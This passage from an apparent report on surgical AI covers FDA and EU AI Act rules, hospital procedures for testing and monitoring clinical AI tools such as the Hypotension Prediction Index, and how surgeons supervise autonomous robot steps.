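| "No-go" zones on live video | Device | Processes medical images |

Nearly everything that works from live data during an operation therefore falls under device rules, while software used in the clinic beforehand may not.

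The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Arnold & Porter explain that the agency considers, among other things, whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces and directs it. The 2022 guidance had treated giving a single recommendation as a reason to regulate software, since the clinician had no options to weigh. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Makers therefore don't have to add inappropriate alternatives to avoid regulation, but the clinician's review becomes more important.

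The FDA can also change which software devices are exempt from the 510(k) requirement. On 16 September 2026, it listed a Federal Register notice about exempting certain radiology software that detects or diagnoses abnormalities, or that alerts staff to urgent scans, such as brain-bleed detectors. If a product no longer needs a 510(k), a hospital's own test may be its first independent check.

### Changing a product after clearance

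Retraining a model may change its behavior in ways no reviewer has seen. If every such change needed a new application, makers would delay improvements and hospitals would keep using older, worse versions. Congress therefore allowed the FDA, from the end of 2022, to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to RAPS, such a plan can spare companies new applications for certain changes.

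In a plan for changing AI software, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Suppose a company sells software that marks "no-go" zones during gallbladder surgery. Its plan might allow retraining on videos from more hospitals if the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test videos and on each type of patient. Under the plan, the company can release only versions that pass, and it documents each change and updates the labelling.

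The plan has to keep the device within its intended use. Updates could make software that only displays a zone draw it more accurately, but letting that software stop the surgeon's instrument at the zone's edge would add a function with new ways to fail, and the maker should expect to need a new submission. This limit stops a company from turning an advisory tool into an autonomous one through a series of small updates.

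Change control plans are becoming routine. In June 2026 the FDA published the classification of a type of imaging software whose official name mentions a change control plan. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, and MedTech Dive reported that guidance on plans for all medical devices was a priority for fiscal 2026.

Separate draft guidance that the FDA issued in January 2025 covers the whole life cycle of an AI device. DLA Piper (2025) lists transparency, bias, data quality, human factors and change management among the draft's main topics. The FDA marked the draft as non-binding and not for implementation, and finalizing it is another priority for this fiscal year.

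A surgical robot may combine one company's arm with another's software. SAGES (2025), a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, calls the FDA's guidance on these plans an important step but objects that current rules leave unclear who is responsible for such a product's performance, safety monitoring and reports of harm. A hospital can reduce this uncertainty by naming one company in the purchase contract to announce every update and receive every complaint.

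Products built on someone else's language model are even harder to control, because the model's owner may change it. According to Arnold & Porter, one possible remedy in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI is for the model's developer to give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to in their own applications.

A US discussion paper considers testing generative AI-enabled medical devices more the way hospitals assess clinicians, because nobody can try every possible question. A benchmark of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour would come first, followed by evidence from real or realistic practice, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

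### The European Union: duties for hospitals too

American device law mostly places duties on manufacturers, and the FDA generally does not regulate how doctors practise. The European Union will also place duties on hospitals.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class, rather than an agency like the FDA. Software that informs treatment decisions is in at least class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Some therapeutic devices are in class III because they also make a diagnosis that largely determines how they treat the patient. The regulation lists closed-loop systems as an example, so a robot that measured the patient and then chose its own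 treatment might well belong there. Makers must also reduce the risk of user error, taking account of users' training and working conditions, but the regulation has no article on human oversight of AI.

The AI Act fills that gap. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess the device. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. Those in charge must be able to:

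- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Cutting the power to a surgical robot that is holding a blood vessel closed could be more dangerous than letting it continue, so the maker has to work out a "safe state" for each function, meaning what the robot should do when someone presses stop.

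Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. A hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must monitor how the system works, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the maker and the authorities and stop using it. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell staff before introducing the system.

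The Act requires the person overseeing a system to have authority as well as training. A nurse who is supposed to watch a robot but does not feel able to interrupt the consultant lacks that authority, however well trained. A hospital can also take on the maker's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes a lower-risk one in a way that makes it high-risk.

None of these duties yet applies to surgical devices. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its main high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products such as medical devices. According to The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026), amendments in June 2026 postponed some obligations to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The August 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical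 devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. A hospital should therefore check the current text before building a compliance programme around Article 26, although naming competent overseers is worthwhile whatever the law requires.

The Act also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

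### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates surgical AI under device regulations from 2002, and Great Britain still accepts many devices certified under EU rules. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare.

For now, the health service has its own checks on surgical robots. According to Mondaq's *The Rise Of Robot Assisted Surgery*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has included six robotic systems for orthopaedic surgery and five for soft-tissue surgery in a three-year plan to gather evidence. The government also plans national registries of robotic surgery data. Registries can show that one robot's patients do worse than another's, but only after many operations, so they complement supervision of each operation.

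### Rules for decisions made in seconds

American and European rules both depend heavily on a person who can review, override or stop the machine, but none of the requirements described above specifies how much time that person must have. If a robot cuts at 10 millimetres a second and a surgeon needs a second and a half to notice a fault and press the stop button, the cut will be 15 millimetres too long. The maker can still point to a working button when a notified body asks about Article 14, even though it did not protect the patient. The Act says people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", which ought to exclude such a design. European standards bodies are supposed to turn that word into testable requirements, and their slow progress was one of the main reasons for the delay to 2028.

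Arnold & Porter report that the FDA asks in a discussion paper whether systems that take several steps by themselves need extra evaluation because people have fewer opportunities to review them.

*AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* (2026), a news article from the journal *Frontiers in Science*, reports that surgeons and researchers at King's College London have called for broader changes to licensing, device classes and monitoring after sale. They argue that regulators authorise a device in the form its maker submitted, but a robot that learns may change afterwards. Change control plans partly address this problem if the maker can foresee the changes.

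Industry has generally argued that the existing rules are flexible enough. Eglovitch (2024) reported in *Groups tell Congress FDA does not need a new regulatory framework* that the device makers' association AdvaMed and the American Hospital Association told a member of Congress that the FDA's framework could accommodate AI. When the FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in use, industry groups urged it to rely on the quality-system rules that makers already follow (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). These groups have an interest in lighter rules because their members would pay for new tests and paperwork.

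They also have a point, because a rule written for today's machines could prevent better ones. If regulators required a surgeon to approve every stitch, the rule would only slow the operation in still tissue. But in tissue that moves with each breath, a robot that waits for approval may put the stitch in the wrong place, while one that adjusts by itself may not. The rule would then make the operation less safe, and regulators might take years to change it.

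Regulators still have reason to define control. Intuitive (2026), the maker of da Vinci, describes its long-term aim as "supervised autonomy" that preserves the surgeon's control and accountability. Nobody can test whether a system meets that aim without first deciding what counts as control.

Regulators could require makers of surgical robots to test how quickly surgeons catch faults, without prescribing a design. For each function that the robot performs by itself, the maker would report how long surgeons who do not expect a fault take to notice and stop it, and how much damage the robot could do in that time. If the damage could be serious, the maker would have to add a fixed boundary or an automatic stop and could not count the surgeon's vigilance as the safeguard. The FDA already requires human-factors validation for some De Novo robots, so this would extend an existing kind of test.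 Even without such a rule, a hospital can ask for both figures before it buys a robot.

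## Choosing, testing and monitoring a tool in a hospital

A tool that a regulator has cleared may still work badly in a particular hospital, because its maker tested it on other patients, with other monitors and other staff. Some advisory software reaches hospitals without any FDA review. Each hospital therefore has to test whether a tool is worth using, and keep checking after staff start to rely on it.

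The most prominent US guidance on choosing, testing and monitoring AI tools in hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. The Joint Commission is the country's main hospital accreditor, and CHAI is a clinician-led group that includes industry members. The guidance has seven elements and covers everything from scheduling software to treatment planning.

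| Element | What hospitals should do |
|---|---|
| AI policies and governance structures | Write policies for choosing and using AI, name someone with technical expertise to lead the work, and keep the board informed |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data, tell patients when AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant" |
| Data security and data use protections | Encrypt data, restrict and audit access, plan for breaches, and limit by contract what vendors may do with exported data |
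| Ongoing quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they validated the tool, then test it locally, more often if it informs clinical decisions |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety-related events | Record harm and near misses in the existing incident system, and share them anonymously with an independent organisation |
| Risk and bias assessment | Find out whether the training data resemble the hospital's patients, and check for bias before and after release |
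| Education and training | Train users on each tool and its limits, and show them where to find its documentation and the hospital's policies |

The guidance leaves hospitals to work out many details. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that doctors don't normally ask patients to consent to each device they use, and ask whether every radiology report now needs a disclaimer. A surgical department could reasonably tell patients about a robot that cuts by itself but not about software that keeps the camera centred.

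Compliance with the guidance is voluntary. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not added it to the accreditation requirements that hospitals must meet to bill insurers. But Palmieri and colleagues expect courts to consider the guidance when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care.

On 27 May, CHAI (2026) published eight playbooks with worksheets and examples for applying the guidance. Days later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for healthcare organisations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and is not an endorsement of any product, so a certified hospital may still be using a poor tool.

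### Before a purchase

A hospital should start by listing the AI tools it already uses, as CHAI advises community clinics to do in its slides *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026). This can be difficult in a surgical department, where a prediction may be built into a blood-pressure monitor, a robot or the electronic health record. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that hospitals with any AI use reported an average of nine uses from a list of 16. Each entry should give the tool's purpose, version and vendor, who sees its output, what they do with it, and which member of staff is responsible for it. That person should also read the vendor's update notes, because an update can add a prediction the hospital did not request.

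The hospital next needs a committee. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest members from senior management, compliance, IT, patient safety and the relevant clinical departments, and say that an existing group can serve as the committee. They say it should help select tools but do not mention a power to refuse them. The hospital should write that power into its policy, or departments may sign contracts before consulting the committee. For a surgical tool, the committee should also hear from the anaesthetists and nurses who will have to respond to its alarms.

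In 2024, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four, according to a federal analysis of survey data, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The analysis compares this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check financial models. But each checker may assume that another has done the work, so one of them should have to sign the final decision.

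A committee that examines every scheduling tool as closely as a surgical one will soon have a backlog. University Hospitals in Cleveland is setting up tiers of approval so that low-risk requests can move quickly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* (2025). CHAI offers a scoring tool for such tiers, based on how close the software is to the patient, how hard its output is to monitor and how much time there is to intervene after an error. The tool gives a lower risk rating when an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts. This is reasonable only if the expert can tell a wrong output from a right one, so the committee should ask for evidence of this before accepting the lower rating.

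The committee can then put questions to the vendor:

- On which patients did you test the tool, and which patients or measurements did you leave out?
- How well does it work for different groups of patients, such as the very old?
- How much better is it than the simplest alternative, such as an ordinary alarm?
- At the setting we would use, how many alarms will it raise per 1,000 patients, and how many will be true?
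- Will you test it on our data before we commit, and give us the full results?
- Who will monitor it afterwards, and how much notice will we get of updates?
- Can we audit you, and can we leave the contract if the tool performs badly here?

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend asking about testing, bias, local validation and responsibility for monitoring, and CHAI's slides add exit clauses and the right to audit. The questions about omitted data and simpler alternatives come from the history of a blood-pressure tool described below. A vendor may answer some of these questions with a "model card", a short document that states a model's intended use and risks. CHAI has a template and a public registry for these cards, Healthcare Dive reports. If a vendor cannot say how many alarms to expect, the committee should not approve the tool until the hospital has measured the number in a local test.

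### What false alarms cost

Suppose a tool predicts a complication that occurs in 2% of operations. Among 1,000 operations, 20 patients will have the complication and 980 will not. With 80% sensitivity, the tool detects 16 of the 20 and misses four. With 90% specificity, it raises false alarms for 98 of the 980. Staff therefore receive 114 alarms, of which 16, or 14%, are true.

Specificity might be only 80% at another hospital, perhaps because its patients are older and their readings more often look abnormal. The tool would still catch 16 patients, but it would raise 196 false alarms, and only about 8% of its alarms would be true. The share of true alarms also falls to about 7% if specificity stays at 90% but the complication is half as common.

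| Per 1,000 operations | Complications caught | Complications missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% have the complication, 90% specificity | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% have the complication, 80% specificity | 16 | 4 | 196 | 8% |
| 1% have the complication, 90% specificity | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff at the first hospital spend 19 hours on alarms per 1,000 operations. Staff at the second spend over 35 hours to find the same number of patients, 16. Twelve of every 13 alarms at the second hospital are false, which makes it tempting to dismiss them after a glance. If staff there have time to check only half the alarms, and cannot tell which ones matter, they will find about eight of the 16 patients, which reduces the effective sensitivity from 80% to 40%.

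Raising the tool's alert threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the tool miss more complications. The right setting depends on how harmful a missed complication is and what staff do in response to an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if staff only recheck the chart, but it might harm the patient if they give a drug.

### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Local validation means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients before relying on it there. The cheapest way is to run it on past records and compare its predictions with what happened. This can overstate the tool's accuracy, because past records are more complete than live ones. For example, a blood result may be filed under the time a nurse drew the sample, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. A test on past records might then let the tool use a result that was not yet available at the time of the prediction.

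A silent run, or shadow deployment, avoids this problem because the tool works on live data while clinicians do not see its outputs. Nobody acts on the alarms, so the hospital can check which predicted complications occur. This becomes harder to measure once staff see the alarms, because they will start to prevent some of those complications. CHAI places the silent run before a small pilot.

A silent run should last until enough complications have occurred, rather than for a fixed number of weeks. In the example above, 1,000 operations produce only 20 complications. If the tool catches 16 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. The range for specificity is much narrower, about 88% to 92%, because it is based on the 980 patients without complications. Hospitals can therefore estimate fairly soon how many false alarms staff will face, but they need a much longer run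 to estimate how many complications the tool will miss.

The same problem limits tests for bias. If a quarter of the patients are over 80, the run includes about five complications in that group, too few to show whether the tool misses complications more often in those patients than in younger ones. The hospital can compare false alarms between groups, but it needs larger studies to compare missed cases. It should ask the vendor for those studies and not report that its own run found no bias.

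### The blood-pressure case

The Hypotension Prediction Index, from Edwards Lifesciences, is an example of why it matters to test tools locally and ask vendors awkward questions. It analyses the pressure wave in an artery and gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient's mean arterial pressure will soon fall below 65 millimetres of mercury for at least a minute. Low pressure during surgery is associated with kidney injury and death afterwards, so a few minutes' warning could be valuable.

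*Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* reports that the index had 88% sensitivity and 87% specificity fifteen minutes before a fall in blood pressure, and 92% for both five minutes before. But the developers counted pressures below 65 mmHg as events and pressures above 75 mmHg as non-events, and left out the range between them.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argued that the developers' choice of non-events made prediction look easier than it is. In real operations, many patients stay at a pressure of 70. The developers' non-events included no such patients, so a reading of 70 appeared in their data only when a fall was coming. A model trained on these data learns to associate 70 with a coming fall, and a test on data chosen in the same way confirms it. An editorial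 in the same journal, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, noted that at one threshold the published curve implied 100% specificity 15 minutes ahead, meaning that every patient who reached the threshold went on to have low pressure. That is hard to believe in an operating room, where bleeding or a surgeon's movement can change the pressure at any moment.

If Enevoldsen and Vistisen are right, the index should mostly repeat the current pressure. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which it did, with a correlation of 0.99 between the index and the simultaneous pressure. In 2024, Vistisen and Enevoldsen published a position paper titled *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*.

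*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the index with an ordinary pressure alarm. The data came from 91 patients at a Dutch hospital whose clinicians did not see the index during the operations, so this was in effect a silent run. The monitor shows a pop-up when the score stays at 85 or above for 40 seconds. Of these alerts, 56% were true, and the average warning was 2.6 minutes. When the researchers counted every alert as soon as the score reached 85, only 31% were true. An ordinary alarm set at 72 mmHg did about as well as these instant alerts, with 27% true and 2.2 minutes' warning.

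The pop-ups did better than the ordinary alarm mainly because of their 40-second delay. When Rellum and colleagues added the same delay to the ordinary alarm, the differences in warning time, missed events and true alarms largely disappeared. They caution that only a trial can show whether the pop-ups and the delayed alarm are equivalent for patients.

In trials, the index has helped to reduce low blood pressure, whatever its score measures. In a trial of 99 patients, the median amount of low pressure, averaged over the operation, was 0.16 millimetres of mercury with the index and 0.50 without it (*The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*). The patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure and received more of a drug that raises blood pressure. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, which pooled 11 randomised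 trials, also found less low pressure with the index, but no significant difference in high blood pressure or kidney injury.

An earlier pilot trial with 214 patients found no reduction in low blood pressure. Its investigators suggested that anaesthetists may not have followed the alerts, because they ignored them, the alerts came too late or the treatment instructions were complicated (*The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*).

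The largest of these trials, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), measured kidney injury in 917 randomised patients from 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients whose anaesthetists used the index and 7.0% of those who had standard care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Overall complications were no less common with the index (31.9% against 29.7%). The index did change treatment, with 89% of patients in the index group receiving drugs to support their blood pressure or heart, compared with 77% in the standard-care group.

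This result does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but the injury was rarer than they had assumed. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of nearly half to an increase of about half. The researchers also did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so nobody can tell whether the alerts failed, the staff did not act on them or the treatment did not help. *Beyond the numbers* (da Hora Passos, Melo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that low pressure may partly be a sign of frailty, in which case correcting it would protect the kidneys less than the association between low pressure and kidney injury suggests. The drugs that raise pressure may also affect blood flow in the kidneys.

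On this evidence, a committee should not buy the index to protect patients' kidneys. A department that wants to reduce low blood pressure could first try adding a delay to its ordinary alarms, if its monitors allow it, and measure the result as a baseline for judging the index.

### Release, monitoring and switching off

A tool that passes the silent run should go first to one surgical team or operating room. CHAI recommends a small pilot to see how the tool affects care and whether staff find it useful, then a wider release with regular audits to help staff decide whether to keep, refine or retire it. The pilot can also show what a silent run cannot, such as whether alarms arrive while the anaesthetist is busy with something more urgent.

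Once a tool is in use, the hospital has to monitor it for drift, a change in performance caused by changes in patients, equipment or practice. Drift may occur if a neighbouring hospital closes and sicker patients start arriving, or if the department buys new sensors. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to check tools more often when they inform or drive clinical decisions, and to agree with vendors on how to communicate updates, since an update may call for an unplanned check.

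A tool's accuracy is harder to check once staff act on its alarms, because a complication they prevent looks like a false alarm in the records. A tool that works well may therefore appear to get worse. The monitoring team should record whether staff acted on each alarm and track measures that treatment affects less, such as the number of alarms before any treatment and the range of readings the tool receives.

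The committee should decide before release what would make it stop using the tool, because by the time something goes wrong the staff may depend on it and the hospital will have paid for it. For the tool in the example above, the conditions could be:

- More than 40 patients with alarms in 250 operations. The expected number is about 28, and if specificity had fallen to 80% it would be about 53, so a count above 40 is unlikely to be chance.
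- A vendor update that the hospital has not tested. The tool goes back to a silent run.
- Serious harm to a patient after a wrong output. The hospital suspends the tool while it investigates.
- Three months in which staff ignore most alarms. Either the tool is wrong too often or nobody has time for it.

Someone with the authority to switch the tool off must be on duty at all hours, and staff must know how to work without it. In Europe, hospitals will also have a legal duty to stop using a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

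### How many hospitals do this

Chang and colleagues found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had monitored models after release. Fewer did so for all or most of their models, with 71% evaluating them for accuracy, 57% evaluating them for bias and 58% monitoring them.

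Palmieri and colleagues cite an analysis of hospitals using AI in which 61% had checked accuracy on local patients and only 44% had used their own data to check for bias. These figures come from the 2023 survey and are close to Chang and colleagues' figures for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models that year, so local testing has probably improved since.

The true figures may be worse than the survey suggests. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, usually through a senior IT manager describing the hospital's own work. Even so, 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models for bias. A hospital could also count a brief look at a vendor's report as an evaluation.

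In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force for it, but according to CHAI's slides, fewer than 30% of health systems have a formal governance framework. These figures may be consistent, since a hospital can have a committee without written rules for testing a tool or switching it off.

More recent figures cover use, not testing. Richwine and colleagues report that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and about two-thirds used predictive AI. Generative AI, used mostly to write notes from recorded consultations, had reached 77% of hospitals, more than double the share a year earlier. Committees set up to check risk scores now have many more products to review.

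### Hospitals that cannot afford all this

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues expect that many of them will buy ready-made products and trust the vendor's assurances. They think the guidance may be "aspirational" for many hospitals. Small hospitals are already less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 59% of those with fewer than 100 beds used it, compared with 96% of the largest. The gap was wider between independent hospitals (37%) and members of a larger system (86%). Hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them locally, according to MedTech Dive, but small hospitals rarely have the staff to build any.

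Even a hospital with enough money to test a tool may have too few cases. If it performs 250 relevant operations a year, it will see about five cases of a complication that affects 2% of patients. It would need about four years to collect the 20 cases in the example above, and even those gave only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Small hospitals therefore have to pool their data or rely on someone else's test.

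Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. State agencies license doctors, so hospitals don't examine every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency does the same for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Biden administration supported the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that a coalition with so much industry involvement could entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator.

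Shared testing would be a good way to measure how many complications a tool misses, since that takes hundreds of cases. But the number of false alarms varies from site to site, so shared testing can't show how many a hospital's own staff will face. Even a small hospital can count its own false alarms. With 250 operations, a spreadsheet and a vendor willing to run the tool silently, it can distinguish 90% specificity from 80% within a year.

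CHAI suggests that clinics explore shared services with peers, and the Joint Commission and CHAI accept that vendors may do some of the monitoring. Vendor monitoring is better than none, but the vendor has an interest in reporting good results, so the hospital should receive the alarm counts and outcome data, not just a summary. A group of small hospitals could share one committee, as long as each hospital can still refuse a tool.

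A hospital that can't manage even a silent run should limit itself to tools whose errors staff will notice at once, such as automatic camera control. It should not use a prediction tool that prompts staff to give drugs or change an operation until another hospital with similar patients has tested it and shared the results.

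## Supervising AI during an operation

An AI tool can pass every test a hospital runs and still be wrong about the patient being operated on. Only the people in the operating room can catch that error in time, so they need something specific to check at each point where the software contributes.

### The plan

Before the first cut, the surgeon has to decide whether the software's proposed route, implant position or region to remove suits the patient today. It helps to sketch a plan from the scan, even a rough one, before opening the software's plan, so that the surgeon can compare the two and see where they disagree. A surgeon who starts from the software's plan tends to look for reasons to accept it. A plan can also look good but be wrong because the scan belongs to another patient, or because it is two months old and the tumour has since grown.

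The King's College London survey, *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, predicts that future systems will offer several options for the next step, each with the probability of a good outcome and a confidence interval. The surgeon would choose one, change it if necessary and carry it out. The intervals would be as useful as the ranking. If two options have estimated probabilities of 84% and 81%, and both estimates could be off by ten points, they give the surgeon no real reason to prefer the first.

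### Matching the scan to the body

Registration links the coordinates of the scan used by the planning software to those of the room in which the robot moves. In bone surgery, the surgeon typically touches several landmarks with a tracked probe, and the software calculates the rotation and shift that best line them up with the same points on the scan. It then displays an average error, which can be misleadingly low because the software chose the alignment to minimize it. A better check is to touch a point that the software did not use, close to where the tool will go, and see whether the screen shows the probe there.

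The check point should be close to the surgical site because the effect of a rotation error grows with distance from the landmarks. If the alignment is off by one degree, a point 20 mm from the landmarks is off by about 0.35 mm, and a point 100 mm away is off by about 1.7 mm. Beside a nerve, that difference could determine whether a screw is placed safely or causes an injury.

An accurate match can also become inaccurate if someone leans on the tracker attached to the patient or the table moves. The surgeon should therefore repeat the check after any knock and again just before each irreversible step. Robots can lose calibration too. In an experiment at UC San Diego, surgeons operating through remotely controlled humanoid robots had to recalibrate them several times during surgery.

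Plans based on earlier scans work best on bone, which keeps its shape. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) contrasts orthopaedic surgery, which has rigid anatomy and optical trackers, with keyhole surgery, where tissue deforms and video is the main source of information. A surgeon should therefore treat a plan based on last week's scan of the bowel as approximate, and should not let a robot follow it without current information about the bowel's position.

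### Labels on live video

During camera-guided surgery, software may colour tissue or label structures on the video. The surgeon should identify the anatomy before turning the labels on. In gallbladder removal, that means clearing away tissue until the cystic duct and cystic artery are clearly visible entering the gallbladder. If the labels then differ from the surgeon's identification, the team has a reason to stop and look again. If the surgeon sees the labels first, automation bias can lead them to accept a wrong one.

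Labels deserve little trust if they flicker or jump when the camera moves, or if smoke or blood obscures the picture. An unmarked area needs as much care as a marked one, because a model that fails to recognise a bile duct will leave it unmarked.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* describes automatic labelling as a complement to the surgeon's expertise that may reduce mental load. It would do so mainly by letting the surgeon search less, which is dangerous when looking for the bile duct, though fine for the spleen.

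### The moving camera

Automatic camera control has some of the best evidence of any autonomous function. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* describes an algorithm for da Vinci that combines instrument positions, data from the robot's arms and the video to move the view and set the zoom. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations in live animals. It provided a consistently better view than a human assistant, and the reported workload was lower.

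*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* calls camera control a natural place to introduce autonomy. The main hazard is that an instrument may leave the camera's view while it is still touching something. If the view moves unexpectedly, the surgeon should stop the instruments before correcting the camera.

### How a robot performs a step under supervision

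Yang and colleagues outline a sequence for robots that steer catheters through blood vessels. Software divides the procedure into subtasks and proposes a plan for each. A clinician reviews and approves the plan. The robot then carries it out under close supervision and pauses if it detects a fault. The same sequence suits most supervised autonomous systems, and each part protects against a different kind of error.

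Approval works best one subtask at a time, because the surgeon can then check each plan against the current view of the surgical site. The surgeon should be able to see the robot's start and end points, its path and speed, and the conditions under which it will stop. An approval should lapse after a pause or a change in the tissue, since a path that was safe before the surgeon moved the liver aside may not be safe afterwards.

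The permitted zone is a three-dimensional boundary around the area where the tool may go. Many times a second, the controller compares the tool tip's position with the boundary and blocks any movement that would cross it. Designers can write this rule separately from the AI that chooses the movements, so the boundary still holds when the AI is wrong. Like the plan, however, the boundary depends on registration, so a 2 mm registration error puts the boundary 2 mm out of place.

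Boundaries can restrict a surgeon's movements as well as a robot's. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* describes a system for repairing an abnormal connection between the windpipe and the gullet in newborns. AI limits how the instrument can move, which guides the surgeon through the awkward looping part of a stitch. Surgeons who used the system reported less physical demand and finished the task sooner.

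The robot also needs a way to detect when it is in difficulty. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) tests one method. The software slightly disturbs the process by which the AI generates a movement and measures how far the resulting path departs from the original. The robot continues if the paths stay close, but if they diverge, it carries out only the early part of the movement, then plans again. The success rate rose from 55% to 60% in handling a needle, and from 55% to 80% in a second set of tasks.

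A test like this detects instability, but a stable AI can still be wrong. If it has mistaken the bile duct for the cystic duct, every disturbed version of the plan may lead to the same wrong place. A low-confidence signal is therefore a good reason to stop, but the absence of one does little to show that continuing is safe.

A separate safety layer can catch some of what the main system misses. *RoboAssist* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that assists in surgery, with a supervising program that runs alongside its planner. In tests within its visual blind zones, the robot made the right protective response 40% of the time without the program and every time with it. An overseer choosing a robot should ask whether it has such a layer and whether that layer uses a different sensor.

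Finally, control has to return to a person. In *SuFIA*, Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues (2024) used a large language model to plan surgical subtasks from spoken or written instructions. Their system returns control to the surgeon when it has too little information to continue. They tested it on four subtasks in simulation and two on a real robot in the laboratory. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes other systems that blend the surgeon's commands with the robot's in proportion to how certain the robot is. This avoids a sudden switch, but the surgeon must always be able to see how much of the movement is the robot's.

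### Why handover is the weak point

An unplanned handover often comes at the hardest moment of the operation. The surgeon has to notice the signal, work out what the robot was doing, get both hands on the controls and choose what to do next. At a console, the hand controls may also have to line up with the instruments before the instruments respond.

A surgeon taking over from a robot needs to know the state of its instruments as well as the state of the patient. If the robot stops while its left gripper is pulling the gallbladder tight, a surgeon who opens that gripper without knowing about the tension may tear tissue or lose the view. Better feedback from the instruments may help. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that da Vinci 5 received European clearance for force feedback in September.

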